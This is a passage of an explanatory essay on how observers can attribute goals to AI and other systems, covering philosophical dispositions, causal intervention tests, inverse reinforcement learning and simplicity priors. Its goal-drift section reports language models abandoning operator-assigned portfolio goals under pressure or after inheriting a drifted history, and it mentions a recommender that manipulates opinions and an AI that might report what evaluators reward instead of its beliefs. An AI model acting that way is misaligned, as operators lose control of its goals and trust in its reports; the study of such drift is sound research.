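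A harder case is a system whose goals and abilities aren't separate. Carlsmith imagines two equally intelligent and fit people who apply to work on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to help them, while Fred enjoys the work for its own sake. Bob will probably be worse at the job despite his best efforts, because horror and pity distract him and make him handle the animals more gently. It isn't obvious whether he does worse because he lacks ability or because he has a competing goal. To measure Bob's goal-directedness, the observer would have to decide whether a version of Bob without compassion is still Bob.

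### Normal conditions

Most people would respond to the erosion argument by saying that a system has a goal if it would achieve it under normal conditions, with nothing interfering. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, shows that philosophers had trouble with the same move when they tried to define *dispositions*, such as being fragile or soluble. A simple definition says that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The counterexamples come in three kinds, and Tugby finds counterparts for goals in each case:

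- **Finks** remove the disposition just when someone tests it. A wire can be live although a device cuts the power whenever something touches it. Similarly, a cat may be waiting at a mousehole to catch a mouse, but lose interest because its owner offers it salmon the moment a mouse appears.
- **Masks**, or antidotes, leave the disposition in place but block its effect. Boron rods stop a pile of uranium from starting a chain reaction. A bird of prey may keep missing its target because the prey casts confusing shadows.
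- **Mimickers** produce the effect without the disposition. A sturdy foam dish would break when struck if the noise made someone nearby tear it apart. The cat at the mousehole would also go after a bowl of cream, although it isn't waiting there for cream.

The definition of an attributed goal handles some of these cases. David Lewis proposed handling finks by considering only cases where the object keeps the internal properties behind the disposition. This resembles the rule that a shift must change the environment and not the system, though one would have to decide whether the salmon changes the cat or only its surroundings. Using regret handles masks that no policy could overcome, but the bird still incurs regret if a less easily confused bird could have caught the prey.

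Tugby explains why the obvious repair, adding "unless something gets in the way", is hard to make informative. A list of possible obstacles would never end. If an obstacle is instead anything that prevents the outcome, the definition requires only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it, which is true of any cat with any goal.

Tugby takes the difficulties as a reason to consider the reverse view, though he doesn't claim to have proved that every such definition fails. On this reverse view, a goal is a real property of a system, and facts about what the system would do are symptoms of that property. A system can then have a goal that it never achieves. But an observer still has to infer the goal from its symptoms, and some environments will be more misleading than others.

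Saul Kripke raised a related objection about meaning in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. One reply is that the person means addition because they would answer 125 if asked for 68 plus 57. Since people make mistakes, and nobody can add numbers that take longer than a lifetime to read, this reply has to be about the sums the person would give under ideal conditions, with no slips, a larger brain and a much longer life.

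Kripke objected that we have no idea what a person with such a brain would do. They might go mad. We can say that they would give the sum only if we assume that they would still mean addition, which is what the ideal conditions were supposed to explain. The same problem arises for the mouse with policy two. With perfect senses and unlimited memory, it would go to distant cheese if its goal was cheese all along, but it would still head for the corner if its goal was the conditional one.

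Jerry Fodor, in *A Theory of Content* (1990), replied that scientists routinely use idealizations without knowing everything that would be true if they were realized. To use the ideal gas law, nobody needs to know what a world of sizeless gas molecules would be like. That is fair, but physicists can also lower the pressure of a real gas and watch its behavior get closer to the law. An experimenter could similarly give an AI system more time, more memory or clearer observations, and check whether its behavior gets closer to one candidate goal than to the others. This test wouldn't assume the answer in advance, but it would cover only the improvements the experimenter can make.

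An observer can also specify the normal range directly, as in Zadeh's definition of adaptivity. This is neither circular nor trivial, but a system may leave the range through its own actions. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields protected the agent, and a monster that hit a shielded agent was destroyed along with the shield. Training runs lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always around. In runs of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, which were now useless, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on runs of 100 steps didn't have this problem. The agent created the monster-free conditions itself by doing well while monsters were around, without the tester introducing anything exotic.

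### Goals that survive pressure but not a bad example

Studies of *goal drift*, in which an AI agent gradually departs from its assigned goal, show how much the choice of family matters for current systems. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a simulated stock portfolio and told them either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions. The models then received news stories and stakeholder emails that urged them toward the other goal, but never directly told them to change goals.

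They measured drift as the fall in the share of the budget invested in stocks that suited the goal. A model that invests 80% in such stocks normally and 60% under pressure has a drift of 0.2. When the prompt merely stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the models that this was their "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every case. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from a reasonable assumption that a fund manager should listen to the fund's stakeholders.

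In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and an even more explicit prompt. Their score is the fraction of the money in stocks that don't suit the goal. Over 30 steps of pressure to abandon profits, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini scored 0, apart from minor fluctuations.

The researchers then had each newer model take over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 steps. The prompt still included the instruction to maximize profits, but the conversation so far was full of decisions that went against it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximizing profits.

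In other runs, the prompt told the agent to reduce emissions first and switch to profits once total emissions fell below a threshold. GPT-4o-mini handled the first phase, which lasted 16 or 32 steps, and the 10 steps after it. Another model then took over. In another test, each model maximized profits for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its prompt to require low emissions instead. The table shows which models consistently followed the goal in the prompt.

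| Model | Direct pressure | Takeover after drift | Takeover after 16-step phase | Takeover after 32-step phase | Own history, reversed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
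| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | No | No | No | No |

A tester who used only direct pressure would have attributed the assigned goal to all seven models, but only GPT-5.1 kept it across all five tests. The researchers ran these tests between December 2025 and February 2026, usually with 10 runs each, so the table doesn't cover later models and may miss rare failures.

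Not every "No" means that a model adopted another goal. After the longer first phase, most of the models recognized that they should now maximize profits and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell the low-emission stocks they already had. In a run without a takeover, Qwen3-235B described two of its stocks as prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, partly because the same models had recovered perfectly in other settings, so they were presumably able to do so here. The models could also have been too cautious about selling. Unclear instructions seem to explain some of GPT-5-mini's trouble, since it did much better after a takeover when it was told explicitly that existing investments were part of the budget.

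The models also did better in a simulated emergency room, where their prompt was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones and the pressure favored treating the sickest first. When they took over from a drifting GPT-4o-mini, only Qwen3-235B still departed notably from the prompt. So these models don't always lose their goals when they take over from a model that has drifted.

A company that has one model continue another's work will produce misleading transcripts during normal operations. It therefore has a reason to test models on them, even though a defender of the models could call such transcripts an abnormal condition, like the shadows that confuse the bird. It has no comparable reason to test a portfolio manager in a world where share prices change at random every second.

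## Tests that intervene on causes

Instead of listing normal conditions, a tester can change the effects of a system's actions. A system that acts to bring about some outcome should then act differently, at least once it knows about the change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

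A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change it if the firm learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow as well as any plug, but it would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

### Finding a goal by experiment

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their method with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right without seeing where the cheese is. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches its chosen side with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left gets it 30% of the time.

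The *object-level variables* are the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese in one run. Each has a *mechanism variable*, which determines how it depends on the others. The mechanism variable is p for the position, q for getting the cheese, and the mouse's policy for the choice. Carrying the mouse to the left-hand square in a single run is an object-level change, and the mouse has no chance to prepare for it. If someone changes p or q for all future runs, the mouse can learn about the change and adapt.

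The procedure has three steps:

1. Change one mechanism while holding all the others fixed except one, and see whether that one responds. Here the mouse's policy responds to both p and q, but p and q respond to nothing.
2. Find out which variables matter to the mouse for their own sake, by cutting each one off from its later effects. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. Its position was therefore only a means. Getting the cheese has no later effects in this model, so the mouse still responds to q.
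3. Check that the mouse responds because of what its choices achieve. If its position no longer depends on its choice, it has no reason to respond to q either, and it should stop.

The procedure therefore labels the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as the utility which that decision serves.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under several assumptions. The most demanding are that every agent maximizes its expected utility after every change of mechanism, and that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way. They also assume that an agent never switches between equally good policies for no reason. A single change that alters the agent's best policy can be enough just to detect a decision, though the procedure may then also detect decisions that aren't there.

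### A route, a place and a piece of cheese

Suppose three mice all choose right in the original setting. One has memorized "go right", one wants to be in the right-hand square, and one wants the cheese. The table shows what each mouse does after it has had time to learn about a change.

| Change | Choosing right gets the cheese | Memorized "right" | Wants the right-hand square | Wants the cheese |
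|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | Right | Right | Right |
| Ice reversed (p = 0.25) | 30% | Right | Left | Left |
| Cheese usually on the left (q = 0.1) | 30% | Right | Right | Left |
| Both | 70% | Right | Left | Right |

Reversing the ice identifies the mouse that memorized a route, and moving the cheese distinguishes the other two mice. On a larger grid, reversing the controls would also identify the mouse that always goes up and then right, while changing its starting cell could not. These tests avoid a limitation of maximum entropy goal-directedness, which is measured only from behavior on the original distribution and so can give a perfect score to a mouse that always turns right.

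The tests are less good at exposing a mouse that can relearn. A mouse that repeats whatever was recently rewarded will also switch sides after enough runs on reversed ice, and so count as an agent. Devaluation tests on rats withhold the pellets to prevent this kind of learning. A rat that presses a lever out of habit would probably pass Kenton and colleagues' test eventually, because it would stop pressing after enough sessions in which pressing did nothing.

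A failure to adapt is also ambiguous. The chicks that chased a retreating food dish may have wanted the food but been unable to learn how the runway worked.

### Which system adapts?

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will keep operating as before, so it is not an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. The trained policy generally doesn't count because it no longer changes.

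This definition gives an awkward result for goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun agent kept running to the right-hand end of the level after the coin had moved. If the coin had been in random places throughout training, the same process would have produced an agent that went for coins. The definition therefore seems to attribute the goal of getting coins to the training process and no goal to the trained network, even though the network's behavior is what needed explaining. A network with memory might still count as having a goal by itself if it can work out during a run that its actions have new effects.

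Including a system's creation process in the analysis can reveal influence that studying the finished system alone would miss. To discourage a content recommender from manipulating people's opinions, developers might reward it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts rather than for actual clicks. But if they built that model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model, which would then change the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a system could still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

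### Different variables, different goals

Kenton and colleagues concede that their labels are meaningful only relative to the model's variables. Their example has three variables: a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer, and whether its readings are correct.

When the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the readings, the procedure labels the blueprint as a decision that serves correct readings, because the designer would draw a different blueprint for a different temperature scale. If a modeler leaves out the blueprint, a change of scale still leads to a different thermometer, so the procedure labels the thermometer as the decision. If a modeler leaves out the readings instead, the procedure labels the thermometer as the goal and the blueprint as a decision that serves it. Kenton and colleagues find all three descriptions reasonable.

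The same thing can happen to the mouse. If the observer's model includes only the mouse's choice and position, the position has no later effects, so the procedure labels it as what the mouse wants. Experimenting with the ice would not correct this, because the cheese isn't in the model. An observer who uses causal interventions to define the family of changes still has to choose what to intervene on, which fits Abel and colleagues' claim that agency depends on a frame of reference.

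The goals attributed to a system also depend on how detailed the model of it is. In an actor-critic learner, the actor picks actions on the advice of the critic, which estimates their rewards. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, an actor that tries to follow the critic's advice and a critic that tries to predict the reward accurately. A coarser model contains one agent, with an incentive to influence its surroundings and its reward.

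### How much of a reward can behavior reveal?

Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds which variables a system's decisions serve, but not how much the system values one outcome over another. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover the whole reward function from behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that behavior in one environment is generally not enough. As Amin and Singh restate the result, a policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action a:

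(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_π and P_a are matrices of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount on later rewards, so (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the policy earns from each state. The condition means that taking action a for one step, in any state, and then returning to the policy would never do better than following the policy throughout. Each action and state gives one inequality, and usually many reward functions satisfy them all.

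Amin and Singh describe an agent in a walled grid that always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also place a smaller value on a square y, which it visits when y lies on one of the shortest paths. Changing the walls can show that the agent values y. Another arrangement of walls can show how much it values y, for instance if the agent prefers y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven steps away.

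They then prove that an observer who can design the environments can recover the reward function to any desired accuracy, apart from its scale and the addition of a constant. The proof relies on strong assumptions:

- There is a known, finite set of states, and the reward depends only on the state.
- The same reward function, which is not constant, guides the agent in every environment.
- The agent behaves optimally in every environment.
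- The observer can choose any probabilities of moving between states, however unnatural.
- The observer sees the agent's full policy, including what it would do in states it never reaches.

The method first finds the best and worst states. The observer pairs up the states and learns which one in each pair the agent prefers by letting it stay in one or move to the other. A single environment can contain all the pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. With 16 states, four experiments find the best state and another four find the worst.

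In each remaining state, the observer then offers the agent a choice between staying there forever and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the best or the worst state. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of the best state is 30%, the current state is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each experiment can adjust the gambles for all the states at once. Seven rounds narrow every value to a range of 1/128, so the whole procedure needs 15 experiments.

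Few experimenters have this much control, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could change a 10-by-10 grid only by building walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best of many methods that used a single maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. Choosing a series of mazes to rule out as many reward functions as possible effectively recovered the values.

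For goal attribution, the most important assumption is that one reward function guides the agent in every environment. Under this assumption, the agent's goal is fixed but unknown, so more experiments can identify it. If a mouse pursued cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, the experiments might eventually rule out every reward function except the constant ones. The result therefore doesn't show that the mouse has a single goal across all mazes.

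### Separating goals from mistakes

The assumption that the agent behaves optimally is just as important. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that without some assumption about rationality, no amount of observation can separate what an agent wants from the mistakes it makes. This is because they treat a policy as the result of a planner acting on a reward function, and for any reward function, some planner would produce the observed policy.

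Suppose a mouse reliably finds its way to the corner of a maze. It might like the corner and plan well, hate the corner and always choose the action that is worst by its own standards, or want nothing and have a planner that produces these movements whatever the reward. All three explanations can predict the same behavior in every maze, including mazes with reversed controls. The mouse that hates the corner adapts to the new controls as skillfully as the one that likes it, because it still finds the worst action. An observer who rules this explanation out is assuming something about how mice plan.

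Choosing the simplest explanation of a policy does not reliably identify the reward behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Any pair that reproduces the policy must contain the information needed to write the policy down. A pair such as "no reward, and a planner that always outputs this policy" contains little else, so it is about as simple as possible. The explanation on which the mouse hates the corner is about as simple as the one on which it likes the corner, because it only reverses the reward and how the planner uses it. Armstrong and Mindermann expect the sensible explanation of a human's behavior, with a realistic set of biases, to be more complex than empty explanations like the no-reward pair.

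This argument depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation takes a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and claim the result only for "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined satisfactorily.

A machine could make serious mistakes when it tries to help someone whose reward function it doesn't know. If every reward function remains possible, whatever the machine does, its regret under at least one of them is at least half the largest regret possible.

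Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about people's rewards or planning that can't be learned from observation alone. People presumably share some of these assumptions already, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Hardly anyone would conclude that a chess player who carelessly loses a queen wanted to lose it. The problem is more serious when people don't share the assumptions needed to interpret a behavior. Someone who resolves to quit smoking and then buys cigarettes may value smoking more than they admit, or may be failing to act on what they value, and watching them pass the shop again won't show which is true.

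### Predicting a system whose goal is known

An observer who knows a system's goal may still be unable to predict what it will decide after a shift. In Bellot and colleagues' medical example, an AI chooses between treatments A and B, and the observer can't tell which it will choose when a second drug holds patients' blood pressure at a fixed level. Data from before the shift still limit how much better the AI can believe one treatment is than the other.

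In the old data, 40% of patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces. B worked for all of these patients and A worked for half of them, so they contribute 40 percentage points to B's overall success rate and 20 to A's. Nobody has observed how the other 60% would respond with this blood pressure, so the observer has to consider the extreme possibilities.

| Responses of the other 60% | A works for | B works for | Advantage of B |
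|---|---|---|---|
| A works for all, B for none | 80% | 40% | −0.4 |
| A works for none, B for all | 20% | 100% | +0.8 |

The AI may therefore believe that B's advantage is anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Since this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either choice. If more than two thirds of the old patients had had this blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, B's advantage would have been positive even in the worst case, and the observer could have predicted that the AI would choose B.

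The calculation assumes that the AI tries to make treatment work as often as possible and that its beliefs about the effects of A and B match the old data. Bellot and colleagues call the second assumption *grounding*. Experience in several environments can narrow the range. But if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, its past behavior doesn't rule anything out.

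Uncertainty about the goal also widens the range. Suppose the AI has its own measure of recovery, which agrees with the official one for at least 90% of the patients the official one counts as recovered. The lowest possible advantage of B then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the lowest possible advantage falls to −1. Bellot and colleagues note that the observer can then draw no conclusion about the decision. An observer therefore can't use these bounds to discover an unknown goal without first assuming something about it.

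### What low regret requires

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent with low regret across a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The model is more accurate when regret is lower, and exact when regret is zero. The paper also proves the converse, that an accurate enough causal model is sufficient for finding low-regret policies.

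The shifts in the theorem are all *mixtures of local interventions* on the environment's variables, plus changes that hide some of the agent's inputs. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on any other variable in the model. It can set the variable to a constant, add a fixed amount to it, or swap "yes" and "no". A mixture applies one of several local interventions at random, with chosen probabilities.

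Such shifts can reveal what an agent knows. Suppose a forecaster has to predict "rain" or "dry" for a place where it rains on 80% of days, and scores 1 for a correct prediction. An experimenter picks a share m of days at random and makes them dry, tells the forecaster the value of m, and gradually increases it. An optimal forecaster switches from "rain" to "dry" when the chance of rain falls to one half. This happens at m = 0.375, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. From the switching point, the experimenter can therefore infer that the forecaster's policy reflects an 80% chance of rain.

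The experimenter can also find out which variables the forecaster's policies treat as causes of rain. If removing the clouds moves the switching point but forcing the barometer to read "low" does not, the policies treat clouds, but not the barometer reading, as a cause. Richens and Everitt's proof uses switching points like these to reconstruct every variable that affects the utility and the causal links between them. The proof shows that the agent's policies together contain this information, but not that the agent stores it in any particular form.

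The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the utility by changing the environment, such as classifying an image or forecasting the weather, so it doesn't directly cover a mouse in a maze, whose moves change its location. It also assumes that the best policy depends on how the environment behaves, since otherwise one fixed policy would be enough. It has rare exceptions, in which a variable affects the outcome but not its average. The theorem doesn't cover shifts that change the goal, and shifts that add new variables or select a biased sample don't fit naturally into its framework.

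*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result and suggests that different kinds of generalization require different amounts of causal knowledge. It also shows that an optimal *myopic* agent, which considers only immediate results, doesn't need to learn the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

Knowing that an agent has a causal model is not enough to tell what the agent uses it for. Richens and Everitt assume that the utility function is known and recover the agent's model of the world, whereas Amin and Singh assume that the environment is known and recover the reward. The goal of Friedl and colleagues' weather-reporting AI is unknown. It might be to report what the AI believes, or to give the answer the AI predicts its evaluators would mark as correct. Either goal would require understanding what causes the weather, so finding a good causal model in the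 AI would not reveal which goal it had.

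## Choosing the family by simplicity, history or internal mechanism

An observer who uses causal interventions still has to decide which variables to change. Someone who believes that one family of shifts reveals a system's true goal needs a reason for choosing that family that doesn't depend on the observer's interests. That reason might be based on the simplicity of the goals or environments, the conditions that shaped the system, or its internal mechanism.

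### Giving shorter goals more weight

The best argument for simplicity is that people already rely on it. In an earlier example, a mouse went to the cheese in all ten tested levels, and 16,384 goals fit its behavior because the target in each of 14 untested cells could be either the cheese or the corner. Suppose an observer writes each goal as a computer program and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Naming one of 14 cells takes about four bits, so a goal with one exceptional cell gets about a sixteenth of the weight of "always the cheese". A goal that lists seven exceptions one by one gets less than a 200-millionth. The observer can ignore nearly all the absurd goals without testing another level.

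*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses a similar idea to decide whether a system has a goal at all. It compares the hypothesis that the system is an *agent* that serves some goal with the hypothesis that it is a *device* that responds by a rule. Langosco and colleagues later compared the same two hypotheses on paths through a grid. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain why it falls in a parabola. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, even though it reacts to the board without searching ahead, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of the network's weights. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way.

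The observer starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of one half, then watches the system and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)]

Orseau and colleagues tested this by moving a triangle around a grid with four colored balloons. The device hypothesis covers every rule that picks a move based on the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which together have 24 possible combinations. It loses probability whenever the triangle meets a new combination, because nothing yet indicates which of the four moves will follow. The agent hypothesis covers agents that head for one of the balloons and sometimes make mistakes, and it loses probability when a move doesn't serve any balloon. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the triangle's moves under each hypothesis, so a lower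 number means a better explanation.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The difference of 6.85 for the magenta balloon corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1 in favor of an agent. For the triangle that runs in circles, the odds are more than 200 million to 1 in favor of a device.

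These odds depend on which goals the observer includes. The comparison did not test whether the fourth triangle wants to avoid walls, because the only candidate goals were the four balloons. In another run, the triangle set off toward the magenta balloon and then turned toward the green one. The device hypothesis scored 64.49 and an agent with one fixed goal scored 92.14, where lower is better. Once the researchers allowed agents that occasionally switch goals, the agent hypothesis scored 30.30, better than the device hypothesis. An observer who excludes goal switching would therefore call the triangle a device, much as an observer who excludes conditional goals finds no goal for the mouse with policy two.

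Orseau and colleagues argue that the observer's initial bias soon fades, because accumulating evidence favors good explanations over bad ones. This is true for behavior the observer sees. But if two goals require the same moves throughout the record, the evidence never changes their relative weight. This applies to all 16,384 goals for the mouse, so the initial weights alone determine what the observer should expect in an untested level.

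Setting those weights also takes some judgment. Orseau and colleagues considered weights that penalize slow programs as well as long ones, and noticed that almost everything might then look like an agent, since the agent hypothesis isn't penalized for its planning method. They suggested doubling the length penalty on goals to compensate. That seems reasonable, but they suggested it because the original weights gave the wrong answers.

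### Giving simpler environments more weight

Simplicity could also govern the choice of environments. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did this in 2007 when they defined the intelligence of a policy π as a weighted average of its success:

intelligence of π = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

The sum covers every environment ν that a computer could simulate. K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν, and V(π, ν) is π's expected reward in ν, on a scale from 0 to 1. An observer who used these weights could leave the family unrestricted and still avoid the no-free-lunch theorem, which applies when every possibility has equal weight.

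The length of a program depends on the language, or more exactly on the *universal Turing machine*, an idealized computer that can run any program. For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters, because one machine can run another's programs with a translator of fixed length. Changing machines therefore changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. Someone who uses the weights to predict a sequence of symbols will make only a limited number of extra errors with a poorly chosen machine.

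Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that scores for agents have no such protection. Suppose that in one world, an agent gets full reward forever if it opens the left door first and no reward ever if it opens the right one. Some machine gives this world 99.9% of the weight. Every policy that starts with the left door then scores above 0.999, and every other policy scores below 0.001. A different machine reverses these scores.

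Another of their machines gives most of the weight to a world that seems ordinary as long as the agent follows one particular policy, but withholds all reward forever once the agent deviates. An ideal agent with these weights will follow the policy as long as it expects even a little reward from doing so, and therefore never finds out whether the punishment is real. For almost any policy a computer can carry out, including "do nothing", some machine gives that policy a score close to the maximum. If only a fixed number of steps matter, some machine makes every policy optimal. In effect, it scrambles the controls at each step, with every scrambling equally likely, so the agent's actions can't change its expected reward.

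In these results, each environment includes its own rewards, whereas someone attributing a goal keeps the goal fixed. But the argument seems to carry over to a goal like cheese, because a world can supply or withhold cheese just as it can supply or withhold rewards. In some languages, the shortest programs describe worlds where only mice that sit still get cheese. An observer using such a language would find that a motionless mouse has almost no average regret and would have to attribute the goal "cheese" to it.

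Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural choices, but they know of no satisfactory way to define a natural one. A 2010 attempt to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another failed because the ranking it needed doesn't exist. One could instead require short translators to and from some ordinary machine, but someone would have to choose that machine, and the requirement might not exclude the bad ones anyway. If the machine that punishes deviation from a favored policy does so whenever the agent expects more than 0.001 of the maximum reward, it needs at most ten extra bits to run ordinary programs. A translator in the other direction can also be fairly short if the favored policy is as simple as "do nothing".

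The reply still seems good enough to dismiss absurd goals. In any language that people use, a goal with seven arbitrary exceptions is longer than the same goal without them. The reply is much less useful for choosing between goals of similar length, such as following a color and following a shape.

An observer could avoid weights by requiring only that the system's policy be *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments.

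If a rival policy dominated any given policy, the two would have to act differently after some sequence of events. But some environment reproduces those events and from then on gives full reward if the agent made the given policy's choice and none if it didn't. The rival does worse there, so it isn't dominant. These environments are simple, so restricting the family to somewhat simpler worlds doesn't help.

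By this standard, any mouse could count as pursuing cheese. With an unrestricted family, we would therefore attribute far too many goals if we required only that a policy be undominated, and almost none if we required low regret in every environment.

### The conditions that shaped a system

One could instead test a system only in the conditions in which it evolved, was trained or does its work. This answers the erosion argument, because failures elsewhere no longer count against the goal. It also specifies which conditions count as "normal conditions", which the phrase alone does not do.

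Many philosophers explain biological functions in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, they hold that an item's function is roughly what items of its type were selected for. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, since animals have pineal glands partly because earlier glands secreted it.

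Ruth Millikan developed the best-known version. She calls conditions *Normal*, with a capital N, if we have to mention them to explain how a device's ancestors performed its function on the occasions that led to its selection. Normal conditions can be very unusual. Hardly any sperm reach an egg, but the presence of an egg is a Normal condition for sperm because the few that found one explain why there are still sperm. *In Defense of Proper Functions* also points out that mechanisms working under the wrong conditions can produce things that are unable to perform their own functions. On her account, those things still have the functions.

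### Flies and pellets

A frog flicks out its tongue at small, dark things that move past it. In a pond, these are mostly flies, but a frog will also snap at pellets an experimenter throws. The candidate goals "catch food" and "catch small, dark, moving things" both fit the frog's behavior as long as only flies go by. With pellets, the frog does well at the second goal and badly at the first.

Frogs didn't evolve among flying pellets, so a family of shifts based on their history can't distinguish the goal of catching flies from the goal of catching small, dark, moving things. Jerry Fodor made this objection in 1990. If all the small, dark, moving things in the frogs' past were flies, then selection for catching flies was equally selection for catching such things.

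Defenders of Millikan reply that we should look at what the response needs to be useful. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates this with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the leopard call run into trees, and those that hear the eagle call look up. Each call represents the situation in which the response would help the monkey survive. Similarly, snapping helps a frog only if food ends up in its stomach, and a fly's dark color doesn't help digestion. The frog's goal is therefore food, and snapping at a pellet is a mistake.

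But the same history can support the other answer. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes Karen Neander's view that a toad's perceptual states represent what they have the function of responding to. Toads with these states caught more flies, and the states respond to small, dark, moving objects, so on her view they represent those objects. Neander and Millikan may partly be answering different questions, hers about perception and Millikan's about what the resulting action is for. Millikan's question seems closer to the question of what a system's goal is.

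Her answer also relies on what would have happened in other environments. If frogs benefited from the food and not the darkness, then dark things without food in them would not have helped, and pale food would have. These are distinguishing environments, although nobody has to test a frog in them. A defender could fairly say that they test a claim about digestion, which biologists can check without watching frogs. But checking that claim doesn't settle how to describe the goal, because catching a fly, getting protein, surviving and having offspring are all part of the chain of events that led to selection.

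*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to solve this problem and reports a consensus that none is convincing. The philosopher Karl Bergman suggests accepting that some representations are indeterminate, and compares this to vagueness. If he is right, more evidence may not break the tie between the frog's two goals.

### The history of a trained model

The same approach applies to trained systems. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) adopts the philosopher Nicholas Shea's proposal that an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped stabilize the behavior in the past. Most language models first learn to predict the next piece of text. Many then get further training in which a *reward model*, a second network trained on human judgments, scores their answers in place of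 human reviewers.

Developers often use this later training to make answers honest, harmless and helpful, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes. But if an answer was true, looked true to reviewers and got a high score, training reinforced all three features together, just as life in a pond rewarded catching food and catching dark things together. The training record can separate these features only where an answer had some of them but not others. For example, if a false answer got a high score, the model changed because of the score.

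An observer also has to decide which part of the history counts. Some philosophers let only recent selection determine a trait's function, because penguins' flippers are not for flying even though natural selection once favored their ancestors' wings for flight. For a language model, that could mean counting only the last stage of training. But Brown and Young's maze agents sometimes kept preferences from the first stage of training through a second stage with a different target, so an observer who went by the last stage would have misdescribed those agents.

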